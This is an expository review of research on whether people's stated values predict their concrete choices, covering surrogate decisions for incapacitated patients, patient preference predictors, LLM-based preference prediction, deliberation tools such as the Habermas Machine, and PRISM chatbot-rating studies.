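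People who completed all five sessions scored how strongly each of eight attributes had influenced them, ranked the attributes, and could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports numerically with the importance of each attribute in a model fitted to the person's choices.

The gap between stated scores and implied importance was largest among people with stable answers, although the difference between groups was only just statistically significant. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people based their decisions on very few attributes but reported more as relevant. For rankings and written descriptions, the gap did not differ significantly between groups.

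They did not test how well the stated weights would predict the choices, nor did they give the weights to a language model. The pattern they found suggests how such a prediction could fail. Suppose a man gives years of life gained a score of 3, and dependents, waiting time and obesity 2 each, but in practice decides almost entirely on years of life. If one patient would gain more years and another is ahead on the other three attributes, adding up his stated scores gives the second patient 6 points and the first 3, but he would choose the first.

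## Medical treatment choices of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Relatives of hospital patients often have to predict what one particular person would choose for themselves, whereas respondents in the kidney studies were choosing between strangers. When patients can't make decisions and have named nobody to make them, most US states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a family member. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a surrogate deciding whether a comatose patient should start dialysis.

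Hospitals depend on predictions of what patients would choose, so medical researchers have studied these predictions for decades. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that hospitalised older adults need a surrogate to make decisions for them at least half of the time, and many of these decisions concern life-sustaining care.

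Nobody can check a surrogate's prediction in a real case. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the patient can't answer and may die, and a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before the illness. Researchers therefore put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the person in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. The person decides whether the doctor should try to revive them if their heart stops.

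### How accurately surrogates predict

A systematic review combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law, and in several studies physicians were less accurate than either.

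Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that gives the same answer for every patient in a given scenario. The rule, which they derived from surveys of Americans, predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios with enough data for a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

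No rule that gives everyone the same prediction can beat predicting the most common answer, so the modal baseline for these scenarios must be at least 78.5%. The surrogates' normalised gain was therefore zero or slightly negative, even though they knew the patients personally. Their predictions may still have contained some information about how individual patients differed. One daughter might correctly recognise that her father has unusual wishes while another wrongly attributes unusual wishes to a father with ordinary ones, and the success and the error would cancel out in the average.

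Talking about treatment beforehand seems an obvious remedy, but the review found that it did not improve accuracy. The studies that Clayton and colleagues collected on dementia and other cognitive impairment are more mixed:

- In a 1998 study of 300 pairs led by Sulmasy, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. If surrogates would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would raise their accuracy to about 74%.
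- In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, discussion went with less uncertainty among surrogates, but no type of advance planning went with fewer errors.
- In a 1997 study of 60 pairs led by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates who listened to the patient discussing their values with a researcher predicted more accurately than surrogates who did not.

Of these studies, the 1997 one comes closest to testing stated values. It suggests that hearing those values can help, although accuracy across the study averaged only 63%.

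### High agreement without knowledge of the patient

A surrogate can also agree with a patient often because almost everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients who had come to an emergency department for reasons other than a stroke, and the companions they named as surrogates. Each pair considered four hypothetical strokes. The options always included tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The alternatives were no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, and two clinical trials of an experimental treatment. One trial assigned equal numbers of patients to the two treatments, and the other, an "adaptive" trial, assigned more patients to whichever treatment was doing better.

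Patients and surrogates agreed 76.5% of the time. To find out how much of this agreement would arise by chance, Bryant and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often patients and surrogates would match if their answers were unrelated but each group kept its overall rate of yes and no answers. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose tPA over no treatment. By chance, both would choose it in 0.975 × 0.975 of pairs and both would refuse it in 0.025 × 0.025, for a total of 95.1%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The observed agreement was 96%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

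The modal baselines in this table come from the patients' answers in the study.

| Choice | Modal baseline | Surrogates' agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 0.18 |
| tPA or clot removal | 90.5% | 87% | 0.07 |
| tPA or an ordinary trial | 78.5% | 74% | 0.11 |
| tPA or an adaptive trial | 58% | 49% | −0.02 |
| Average | 81.1% | 76.5% | – |

Surrogates did worse than the modal baseline in all four scenarios, including the three with a positive kappa. In the clot-removal scenario, for example, surrogates chose the procedure for two of the 19 patients who wanted it (11%) and nine of the 181 who didn't (5%). The higher rate among patients who wanted it makes kappa positive, but surrogates still did worse than the baseline because nine of their 11 departures from the most common answer were wrong.

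Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates the surrogates' performance. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa can be low despite few disagreements, because the agreement expected by chance is so high. This is known as the kappa paradox. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such cases. It gives 0.96, 0.87 and 0.63 for the first three scenarios and −0.01 for the last.

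AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often a surrogate would authorise the treatment the patient wants. But a surrogate who always chose tPA over no treatment would have an AC1 of about 0.97 and a kappa of 0 without knowing anything about the patient. Kappa is therefore better for detecting whether surrogates know what the individual patient wants, although the first scenario provides little evidence either way, because only five patients refused tPA and surrogates identified one of them.

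The adaptive trial is more informative because patients were divided, and surrogates predicted their choices no better than chance. Yet the surrogates' average certainty that the patient had made the same choice was 7.5 out of 10. Some surrogates may have given their own preference, since the researchers read them and the patients the same scenarios in identical words. The trial was also hard to explain, so some patients might have answered differently on another day. Test-retest agreement is unknown because each patient answered only once.

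### Do relatives know what the person values?

Some ethicists propose that surrogates should rely on a patient's whole life story, including their relationships, beliefs and past decisions, instead of guessing isolated choices. This only works if surrogates know the story well enough. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do, using 90 pairs of relatives (spouses, siblings, or a parent and child) at a hospital in Saudi Arabia.

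Each participant sorted 47 statements about the end of life into nine categories, from lowest to highest priority. The statements included "I don't want to die alone" and "I want to die maintaining my sense of humor." Participants then sorted all 47 again as they thought their relative would.

The predicted rankings correlated at 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking, but at 0.68 with the participant's own. Participants seem to have started from their own preferences. After Hammami and colleagues removed the influence of the participant's own ranking, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26. Even this figure may overstate how well participants knew their relatives as individuals, because the correlations were calculated across statements, and knowing which statements people in general rank highest could raise them.

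Participants also said whether each of four outcomes, such as no longer recognising family or friends, would be acceptable to them and to their relative. They predicted all four of their relative's answers correctly in 52% of cases. Their accuracy on individual answers was about 76%, based on averaging the figures for each outcome and type of pair. Predicting "unacceptable" for everyone would have been about 79% accurate.

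Relatives did slightly better at predicting how far the family should be involved in medical decisions. They picked the right one of five options 47% of the time, while always picking the most common option for a conscious patient would have been right 43% of the time. Feeling familiar with the other person's healthcare preferences made no significant difference to accuracy on any of these measures. Spouses were the most confident surrogates, but siblings were the most accurate on the four outcomes.

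Hammami and colleagues did not use the rankings to predict treatment choices, so their study can't show whether a correct life story would help. But one possible explanation for surrogates' errors, based on their findings, is that surrogates misjudge the person's priorities. Another study in Clayton and colleagues' review, led by Whitlatch in 2009, supports this explanation. Among 267 pairs, surrogates correctly judged how important a value was to the patient for only 33% of the values, and they usually underestimated its importance.

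A second explanation is that, as in the moral dilemmas, even accurate knowledge of someone's priorities may not determine what they would choose. Surrogate studies can't easily separate these explanations, but researchers can do so by giving software the patient's own statements instead of a relative's impression of them.

### Software that predicts treatment choices

The earliest proposals used data about other people instead of the patient's own statements. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying many people about hypothetical treatments, then predicting an incapacitated patient's choice from the answers of people with similar demographics. They called this a patient preference predictor. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would be based on other people's values.

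Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working machine-learning prototype for predicting patients' preferences. They tried several techniques on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. Average accuracy reached 70.6%, which they describe as on par with or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

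The comparison is loose because the surrogates' 68% comes from different people answering different questions. Changing the scenarios alone raised the accuracy of Shalowitz and colleagues' surrogates by ten points, several times the prototype's lead. According to the medical podcast Code & Cure, age and sex were stronger predictors in the prototype than personal values or medical history. If so, the 70.6% is mainly evidence about how treatment preferences vary between groups of people.

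Language models can learn from a patient's own choices instead. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in a few attributes, such as benefits and side effects. They created synthetic patients from real choice data, showed GPT-4 a sample of each patient's choices, and had it predict other choices by the same patient. Its accuracy was 70.5% in one experiment and 69.9% in another.

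In a third experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In the kidney allocation data, by contrast, the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested showed little or no systematic gain from 20 example choices. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the treatments differed more clearly, and people probably also agree more on such questions.

The synthetic patients may explain part of the contrast. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say that the earlier accuracy of about 70% was obtained on homogeneous preference data, and ask whether language models can predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ. When patients have similar preferences, a model can learn what all of them want from ten choices by one of them. The improvement from five to ten examples is therefore weak evidence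 that GPT-4 learned anything distinctive about a patient.

Other prototypes have real users but little evidence of accuracy so far. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. The study examined how participants coped with the task and what features they wanted, and did not set out to measure how well the agent predicted. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* uses a person's responses to scenarios to learn how priorities such as comfort and longevity shift with the circumstances. The university reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't say how many people took part or whether they made their own choices before seeing the system's suggestion. If they saw the suggestion first, it could have persuaded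 some of them to agree.

### Value ratings compared with decisions in scenarios

A small 2026 study of "dilemma training", with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, bears more directly on stated values. A language model predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices correctly, while the surrogates predicted 55.0%. The model was 15 percentage points more accurate when given the patients' decisions in scenarios and their open-text answers than when given only their ratings of values.

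That 15-point difference bears on the second explanation for surrogates' errors. The ratings came from the patients themselves, so no relative could have misremembered them, but they still left out much of the information the model needed. The model received both the decisions and the text, so the comparison doesn't show which of them supplied that information. The text can itself come close to deciding a case, as when someone states a general value by writing "I'd put up with pain, but not with being fed."

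Twelve pairs can support only rough conclusions. Suppose the model's advantage over the surrogate varied from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce if each patient judged five scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the average advantage of 26.7 points would run from about 8 to 46 points. The model would probably be better than these surrogates, though how much better would be unclear. With the same spread, the interval for the 15-point gain would run from −4 to 34 points, which includes zero.

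The surrogates' 55.0% is also well below the usual 68%. Against typical surrogates, the model's lead would be about 14 points instead of 27. Since surrogates in larger studies are often less accurate than the modal baseline, beating them is a modest achievement. Small samples can also produce extreme results, as in a 2009 study of 14 pairs included in Clayton and colleagues' review. Volandes and colleagues showed some of the surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia, while the others heard only a description. All of the first group predicted correctly, compared with 33% of the second, the highest and lowest accuracies in the review.

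### Are personalised predictors either unnecessary or unhelpful?

Earp and colleagues have proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. In its best-known form, it is a language model fine-tuned on a patient's emails, messages, social media posts and other records. They hope that it would answer the objection about autonomy, because its predictions would draw on the patient's own words. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it can't do what they want:

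1. A P4 should be accurate, and its predictions should also rest on evidence of the patient's own values, rather than on correlations across the population.
2. The patient's records either contain evidence that bears directly on the decision or they do not.
3. If they do, the family and doctors can examine that evidence themselves. The P4 is then unnecessary, and also worse than the original, because fine-tuning discards the date, the audience and the tone.
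4. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data. Even a correct prediction then fails the second requirement, so the P4 is unhelpful. It may also mislead the family, who will assume that the answer came from the patient's records.
5. A P4 is therefore always either unnecessary or unhelpful.

Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A doctor who reads that message learns more than one who reads only the P4's prediction. In another version, Alice's records contain nothing relevant, but the P4 still predicts that she wants life support.

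In the third version, the evidence conflicts. For years Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but lately she has confided her doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expect to hear. Marchegiani thinks a fine-tuned model would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often. She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead, which would search the records for statements on both sides and show them word for word, with dates and sources. The family and doctors would then weigh these statements.

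Earp and colleagues wrote their paper before Marchegiani's appeared, but several of their arguments apply to hers. Against the fourth premise, they say that how far a fine-tuned model falls back on its general training depends on technical choices, and that only experiments can settle how serious the problem is. Starke and Jox had raised this worry before building their own prototype. Marchegiani accepts in a note that whether predictions can be accurate without direct evidence is an empirical question. She adds that a P4 should have to outperform both a retriever and human surrogates, and by enough to justify the loss of transparency.

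In reply to the third premise, they argue that a P4 could infer a person's underlying preferences and apply them to a situation the person never discussed. This reply seems methodologically stronger, because evidence can be relevant to a decision without containing the answer.

Suppose a woman has said that she would accept a month on a ventilator for an even chance of living at home again, but would refuse it for a one-in-ten chance. Her records don't mention a 70% chance, but her answers imply that she would accept it. If pain, independence and the burden on her family also vary, a relative could easily miss what her answers imply, and a model might not. The second premise barely accounts for such cases, where there is evidence of what the patient would choose but no direct statement.

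A retriever would also leave the interpretation to surrogates. Marchegiani's example of its output includes, as a possible reason to continue treatment, an email in which Alice calls her faith a big part of who she is. A surrogate would still have to decide what her faith implies for life support, and surrogates have a poor record on such questions. Better evidence might help them decide better, but Marchegiani presents the retriever as a proposal that still needs testing.

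The two approaches could be combined. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains a prediction by citing an email in which the patient, after a friend's father had a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The family could then check the email. Marchegiani objects that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to particular records, so the stated reason might not be what produced the prediction. If the model received the relevant records in its prompt, the family could at least see what it had been given.

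Marchegiani extends her argument to models trained on answers to hypothetical treatment questions, as in dilemma training. She says people willing to answer such questions could instead complete an advance directive, a document that records their wishes for future care. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigning for advance directives have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. They also suggest that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct while they still can, turning an uncertain prediction into an explicit statement.

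Both sides cite the figure of 85% for interview-based simulations, which Toubia and colleagues also quote, and treat it as ordinary accuracy. It is a normalised figure, the accuracy on survey answers divided by participants' own consistency. Earp and colleagues write that 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but it can't be compared with the surrogates' 68%, because nobody has divided that figure by patients' own consistency.

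Earp and colleagues also want a P4 to depart sometimes from the choice a patient would actually make. If a man would refuse an intravenous drug only because he is terrified of needles, they think the P4 should recommend the treatment that fits his deeper values. A test that compares predictions with people's own choices in scenarios would count that recommendation as an error. To count it as correct, researchers would need another way to establish what his deeper values require, and his stated values alone may not be enough.

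## Judgments of statements and of chatbot answers

Researchers have tried to use a person's survey answers or written opinions to predict whether they will agree with a political statement, or which of two chatbot answers they will prefer. If the predictions were accurate, a town could estimate how its residents would react to a proposal before showing it to them, and a chatbot could choose the answer a particular user would like best.

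### Predicting agreement with a new statement

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted to summarise a large group's opinions in five statements, each representing a fifth of its members. A language model writes many candidate statements, and participants never see most of them, so the method must predict how much each participant would agree with each statement.

In one pilot, 100 US residents answered four open questions about how far chatbots should personalise their answers. They also rated six statements, each of which proposed a rule for chatbots, justified it and gave an example. The scale ran from 0 (the statement captures the participant's full opinion "not at all") to 4 ("perfectly"). Fish and colleagues predicted a rating as follows:

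1. The prompt begins with the participant's written answers.
2. It continues with other statements the participant has rated, each followed by the rating and the participant's short explanation of it.
3. It ends with the new statement, at the point where the rating would come next.
4. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the researchers average the ratings using these probabilities as weights. If the model gives 20% to a rating of 2, 50% to a rating of 3 and 30% to a rating of 4, the prediction is 3.1.

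To validate the method, the researchers withheld each of the six statements in turn and left the other five in the prompt. The 600 resulting predictions were typically within one step of the participant's actual rating. For at least one statement, however, predictions could be that close without any information about the participant. Only three of the 100 participants thought that a rule requiring chatbots to offer an opt-out from personalisation captured their opinion "poorly" or "not at all", so predicting a 3 for everyone would have been within one step for the other 97.

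The current version of the paper covers abortion policy and tests the method on 500 withheld ratings from 100 people. On a 7-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and they put 86.7% of pairs in the right order. The topic probably makes prediction easier, because one sentence of a written answer can reveal which side a person is on. The prompt also included four of the participant's other ratings as examples, so the results don't show how accurate predictions from the written opinions alone would be.

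In the sequel, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) gave GPT-4o only what a person had written, without the ratings, and had it score the person's agreement with a statement from 1 to 6. The model also scored how much of the person's detail the statement contained, and the researchers lowered the agreement score for vague statements, which the model tended to overrate.

They tested this on votes from Polis, an online platform where people post comments on a local or national issue and vote on each other's. In a discussion about Bowling Green, 51 users had upvoted at least five comments by others and downvoted at least five. For each user, they picked five upvoted and five downvoted comments. The average predicted score was higher for the upvoted comments than for the downvoted ones for 84% of users, compared with 50% from guessing.

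Averaging over five comments hides many errors on single comments. If the scores follow a bell curve and the method works equally well for everyone, 84% on averages of five corresponds to about 67% when comparing one upvoted comment with one downvoted comment. Boehmer and colleagues don't compare the result with a baseline that scores each comment by its general popularity, which could also do better than guessing.

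A second prompt, in which the model reasoned through several steps before scoring, was also right for 84% of users. Boehmer and colleagues then measured the gap between the two average scores for each user. Across users, the gaps from the two prompts correlated at only 0.13, which they present as evidence that the two methods are fairly independent. The low correlation also suggests that the size of a user's gap depends heavily on the prompt and is a poor guide to how predictable that user is.

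### The Habermas Machine's reward model

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a similar prediction step in the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements people with different views can endorse. Participants in the UK, usually in groups of five, each wrote a paragraph averaging 65 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote candidate statements for the group. A second, the personalised reward model, predicted how much each participant would like each statement. The system turned these predictions into a ranking for each participant and combined the rankings as in a ranked-choice election.

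The reward model learned from participants' rankings. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the system, explains the training in more detail. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a number. Training adjusts it so that the candidate the person preferred gets the higher number. The researchers trained it on 10,434 such comparisons and measured how often it scored the preferred candidate higher on test questions, including questions unlike those in training. The second round of training added more than a third of the comparisons, but accuracy rose by only about 1% from the first round.

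The main evidence for the final system concerns groups. Participants preferred its statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes the high endorsement mostly to the simulated election, based on experiments that removed parts of the system.

The election could raise endorsement even if the reward model ranked the candidates identically for every participant. If one candidate were clear and moderate and the others were clumsy, such a model would still select the good one, without using anything the participants had written.

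The inputs are also much closer to the verdicts than answers to a value questionnaire would be. Someone who has just written that 16-year-olds pay tax and deserve a vote has nearly given their verdict on a statement that supports lowering the voting age. Their paragraph is less useful for predicting how their verdicts would differ between two statements that both support the change but attach different conditions to it.

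### What people want from chatbots and what they rate highly

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains people's descriptions of what they want from chatbots in general and their ratings of particular answers. Sorensen and colleagues also used its chatbot data to test inferred value profiles. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, completed a survey in late 2023 in which they rated how important it was that a language model be, for example, factual, safe or creative. They also described their own values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Each person then had up to seven conversations. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale with underlying scores from 1 to 100.

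*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether the importance ratings predict the ratings of answers. It used statistical models, so it measures how much usable information the survey contains, not how well a language model interprets it.

Their baseline treats all participants alike, predicting how highly they rate an answer from its length, formatting, relevance and other features, which chatbot wrote it, and where it appeared on the screen. When a participant had rated two answers differently, the baseline predicted the preferred one 65.8% of the time. The researchers then added different kinds of information about the participant, always testing on conversations and people that the model had not learned from.

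| Information added to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Importance ratings, linked to features of the text | −0.23 |
| Importance ratings, linked to other people's impressions of each chatbot | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with chatbots | −0.55 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Preferences for text features, learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
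| Preferences for particular chatbots, learned from the person's other ratings | +0.13 |
| The person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible statistical model | +1.11 |

The researchers tried four ways of using the importance ratings, and none detectably improved accuracy. The best personal information produced about one more correct prediction in every 770. Of the personal additions, only the comments had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and one such result in 12 comparisons could be due to chance.

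Past ratings helped no more than the comments did, although they had been the strongest evidence in most of Sorensen and colleagues' datasets. The typical participant had only six conversations, which may be too few to learn from. Nobody rated the same answers twice, so it is unclear how far above 65.8% any prediction could get.

### Why the importance ratings added so little

One reason is that participants rated nearly everything on the list as important. Average ratings out of 100 were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy, 87 for fluency and 81 for safety. Chen and colleagues therefore mostly used relative priorities, which show what a person rated higher or lower than their own average. But when someone's ratings are close together, their relative priorities don't predict trade-offs well, as in the everyday dilemmas.

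The survey also left out answer length, the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than average for its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones.

These features may partly explain what people mean by words such as "factual". Chen and colleagues tried to measure factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words. Participants did not find answers with more of these noticeably more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. A participant who asks for facts may therefore favour longer answers, and a model that interprets the request literally will base its predictions on the wrong feature.

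The researchers then replaced the text features with other participants' impressions of each chatbot. This time, people who gave an attribute higher priority did rate chatbots higher if others had found them strong on that attribute. The importance ratings therefore contain some individual-level signal, but it is weak. A one-standard-deviation difference in priority changed the effect of others' impressions on the rating by less than one point on average. A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so an effect of that size rarely changes which answer comes first.

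More specific statements were better evidence about specific preferences. After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, which their relative priorities on the survey did not show. The researchers' automatic coding found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and it missed most indirect requests. This limits how much the comments could improve overall accuracy.

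Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but most of these differences would not reverse a prediction. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. For the other 91%, the baseline is right to favor longer answers, and personal information can only refine how strongly it should do so. Six conversations per person were too few for that refinement. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average.

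People may also emphasise different themes when describing an ideal chatbot than when comparing actual answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted the themes in PRISM's survey responses and in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2.

| Theme | General wishes (PRISM) | Reasons for actual choices (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
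| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

Even for people who sincerely care about fairness, it rarely matters when they are choosing between two explanations of how to format a spreadsheet. The two datasets involve different people and tasks, so the table can't show that any individual's reasons differed from their stated wishes.

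### A language model in the participant's place

A language model might extract more from PRISM's written statements than Chen and colleagues' statistical models did. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*, which invited PRISM's participants back after two years. The 530 who returned talked with four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant from the person's demographics, written wishes for an AI and description of their own values.

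In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the harder version, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them.

| Source of the ranking | Picked the participant's favourite | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
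| The participant's own ratings of the four conversations | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's tau is the share of chatbot pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant did.

Random order is a weak baseline, because participants agreed to some extent about which chatbots were better. The most popular one, which the researchers had trained on PRISM ratings, was 1.7 times as likely as the standard chatbot to come first, and the other two were 1.6 and 0.8 times as likely. These ratios imply that always naming the most popular chatbot would have been right about 33% of the time (1.7 / 5.1). GPT-4o was therefore roughly seven points above this modal baseline in the easier version and no better than it in the harder one.

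The 68.8% comes from comparing participants' rankings with the ratings they gave in the same session, so it is not a test-retest figure either. Using it as a stand-in for test-retest agreement gives a normalised gain of about 0.19 in the easier version.

The stated values may explain little of even that gain, because the conversations also contained clues. For example, a person may thank one chatbot and argue with another. Kirk and colleagues did not run a version without the personal profile, which would have separated the effects of the two sources.

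Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order of the chatbots rather than from anything about the participants. The researchers randomised this order, so each position should have won about a quarter of the time. In the harder version, GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. People slightly favoured the last position. The researchers describe their set-up as relatively naive, and a newer model or a better method could reduce this bias.

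Changes in what people wanted are unlikely to explain the poor predictions. When participants were shown the wishes they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Almost half made edits when invited to, but the edits were usually small.

Personal information also did little to improve the chatbots' answers. When participants chose among four first answers, they picked the one from a chatbot trained on everyone's PRISM ratings 28.5% of the time, and the one from a chatbot that had also learned from their own ratings 31.8% of the time. They picked the standard chatbot's answer 22.0% of the time, and the answer from a chatbot given a description of them in its prompt only 17.7% of the time. The chatbot given the description wrote shorter answers, which accounts for much of its disadvantage.

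### Principles for AI behaviour and verdicts on it

No published study appears to have asked individuals for their principles about AI behaviour, collected their verdicts on specific AI actions, and then repeated the cases to measure consistency. PRISM comes close to the first two steps. PRISM-X checked whether participants' general wishes had changed, but they wrote new messages and judged different chatbots, so it could not measure whether their verdicts were stable.

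For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) collected another suitable set of questionnaire answers but did not set out to predict participants' judgments from them. Their 992 participants reported their demographics, life events and hobbies and completed psychological scales, then discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In one of three conditions, the chatbot received a summary of the participant's answers so that it could tailor its advice. The researchers studied how this affected outcomes such as closeness to the AI and willingness to share personal information.

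In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model guided 30 people through a dialogue in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. A second model then used the dialogue to predict each person's verdicts on new behaviour, and was 9–12% more accurate than a similar model without the reflective dialogue. The dialogues combine principles with example judgments, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

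*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) compares such dialogues with learning from verdicts. In one of its studies, which used the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, predictions from the dialogues were 65% accurate on average, 12 points better than a simpler language-model baseline. A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own verdicts reached 79%, and a single network trained on everybody's verdicts reached 77%. As with the kidney choices, one rule for everyone did better than a language model with information about the individual, and fitting the rule to each person added little.

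## Kinds of cases in which abstract answers say little

An abstract answer can help predict a verdict only if people's answers vary, their verdicts vary, and the two are related. Each of these conditions failed in at least one of the preceding studies, and the failures fall into six kinds of case. In the table, "direct" means that researchers had abstract answers and judgments from the same people. The other entries are inferred from a plausible mechanism and less complete data.

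| Kind of case | Why the abstract answer adds little | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone endorses the principle | People hardly differ in their answers | Arithmetic, plus a direct test on chatbot answers |
| Nearly everyone reaches the same verdict | The common verdict is already the best guess | Direct |
| Two endorsed values conflict | Nobody asked how much of one the person would give up for the other | Direct for value rankings, inference for verdicts |
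| The verdict depends on a fact or on the meaning of a word | People who share a principle read the case differently | Mostly inference |
| The person is close to indifferent | The verdict changes between occasions | Direct for the instability, inference for the abstract answers |
| Money, effort or reputation is at stake | The general question costs nothing to answer | Mostly inference |

One case can belong to several kinds. In the bedside lie, honesty, which most people value, conflicts with kindness, and a person's judgment may depend on whether the mother really wanted to know.

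### Principles that nearly everyone endorses

Prothro and Grigg (1960) gave the classic demonstration in a political science study, *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*. They interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each of five general statements, such as "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy."

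The interviewers also read ten statements that applied these principles to questions such as whether a Communist should be allowed to give a speech in the city, and whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on projects paid for by taxes. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any statement, and on more than half, voters were closer to an even split than to unanimity. A majority in Ann Arbor gave the answer that conflicts with the general principles on four statements, and a majority in Tallahassee did so on six.

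Prothro and Grigg published percentages for groups, so their data don't link each person's principle to that person's verdict. The percentages still imply that at least 44% of voters endorsed both the principle of equal influence and a restriction that contradicts it, because most voters in both cities wanted to restrict the tax referendum to taxpayers and at most 5.3% rejected the principle.

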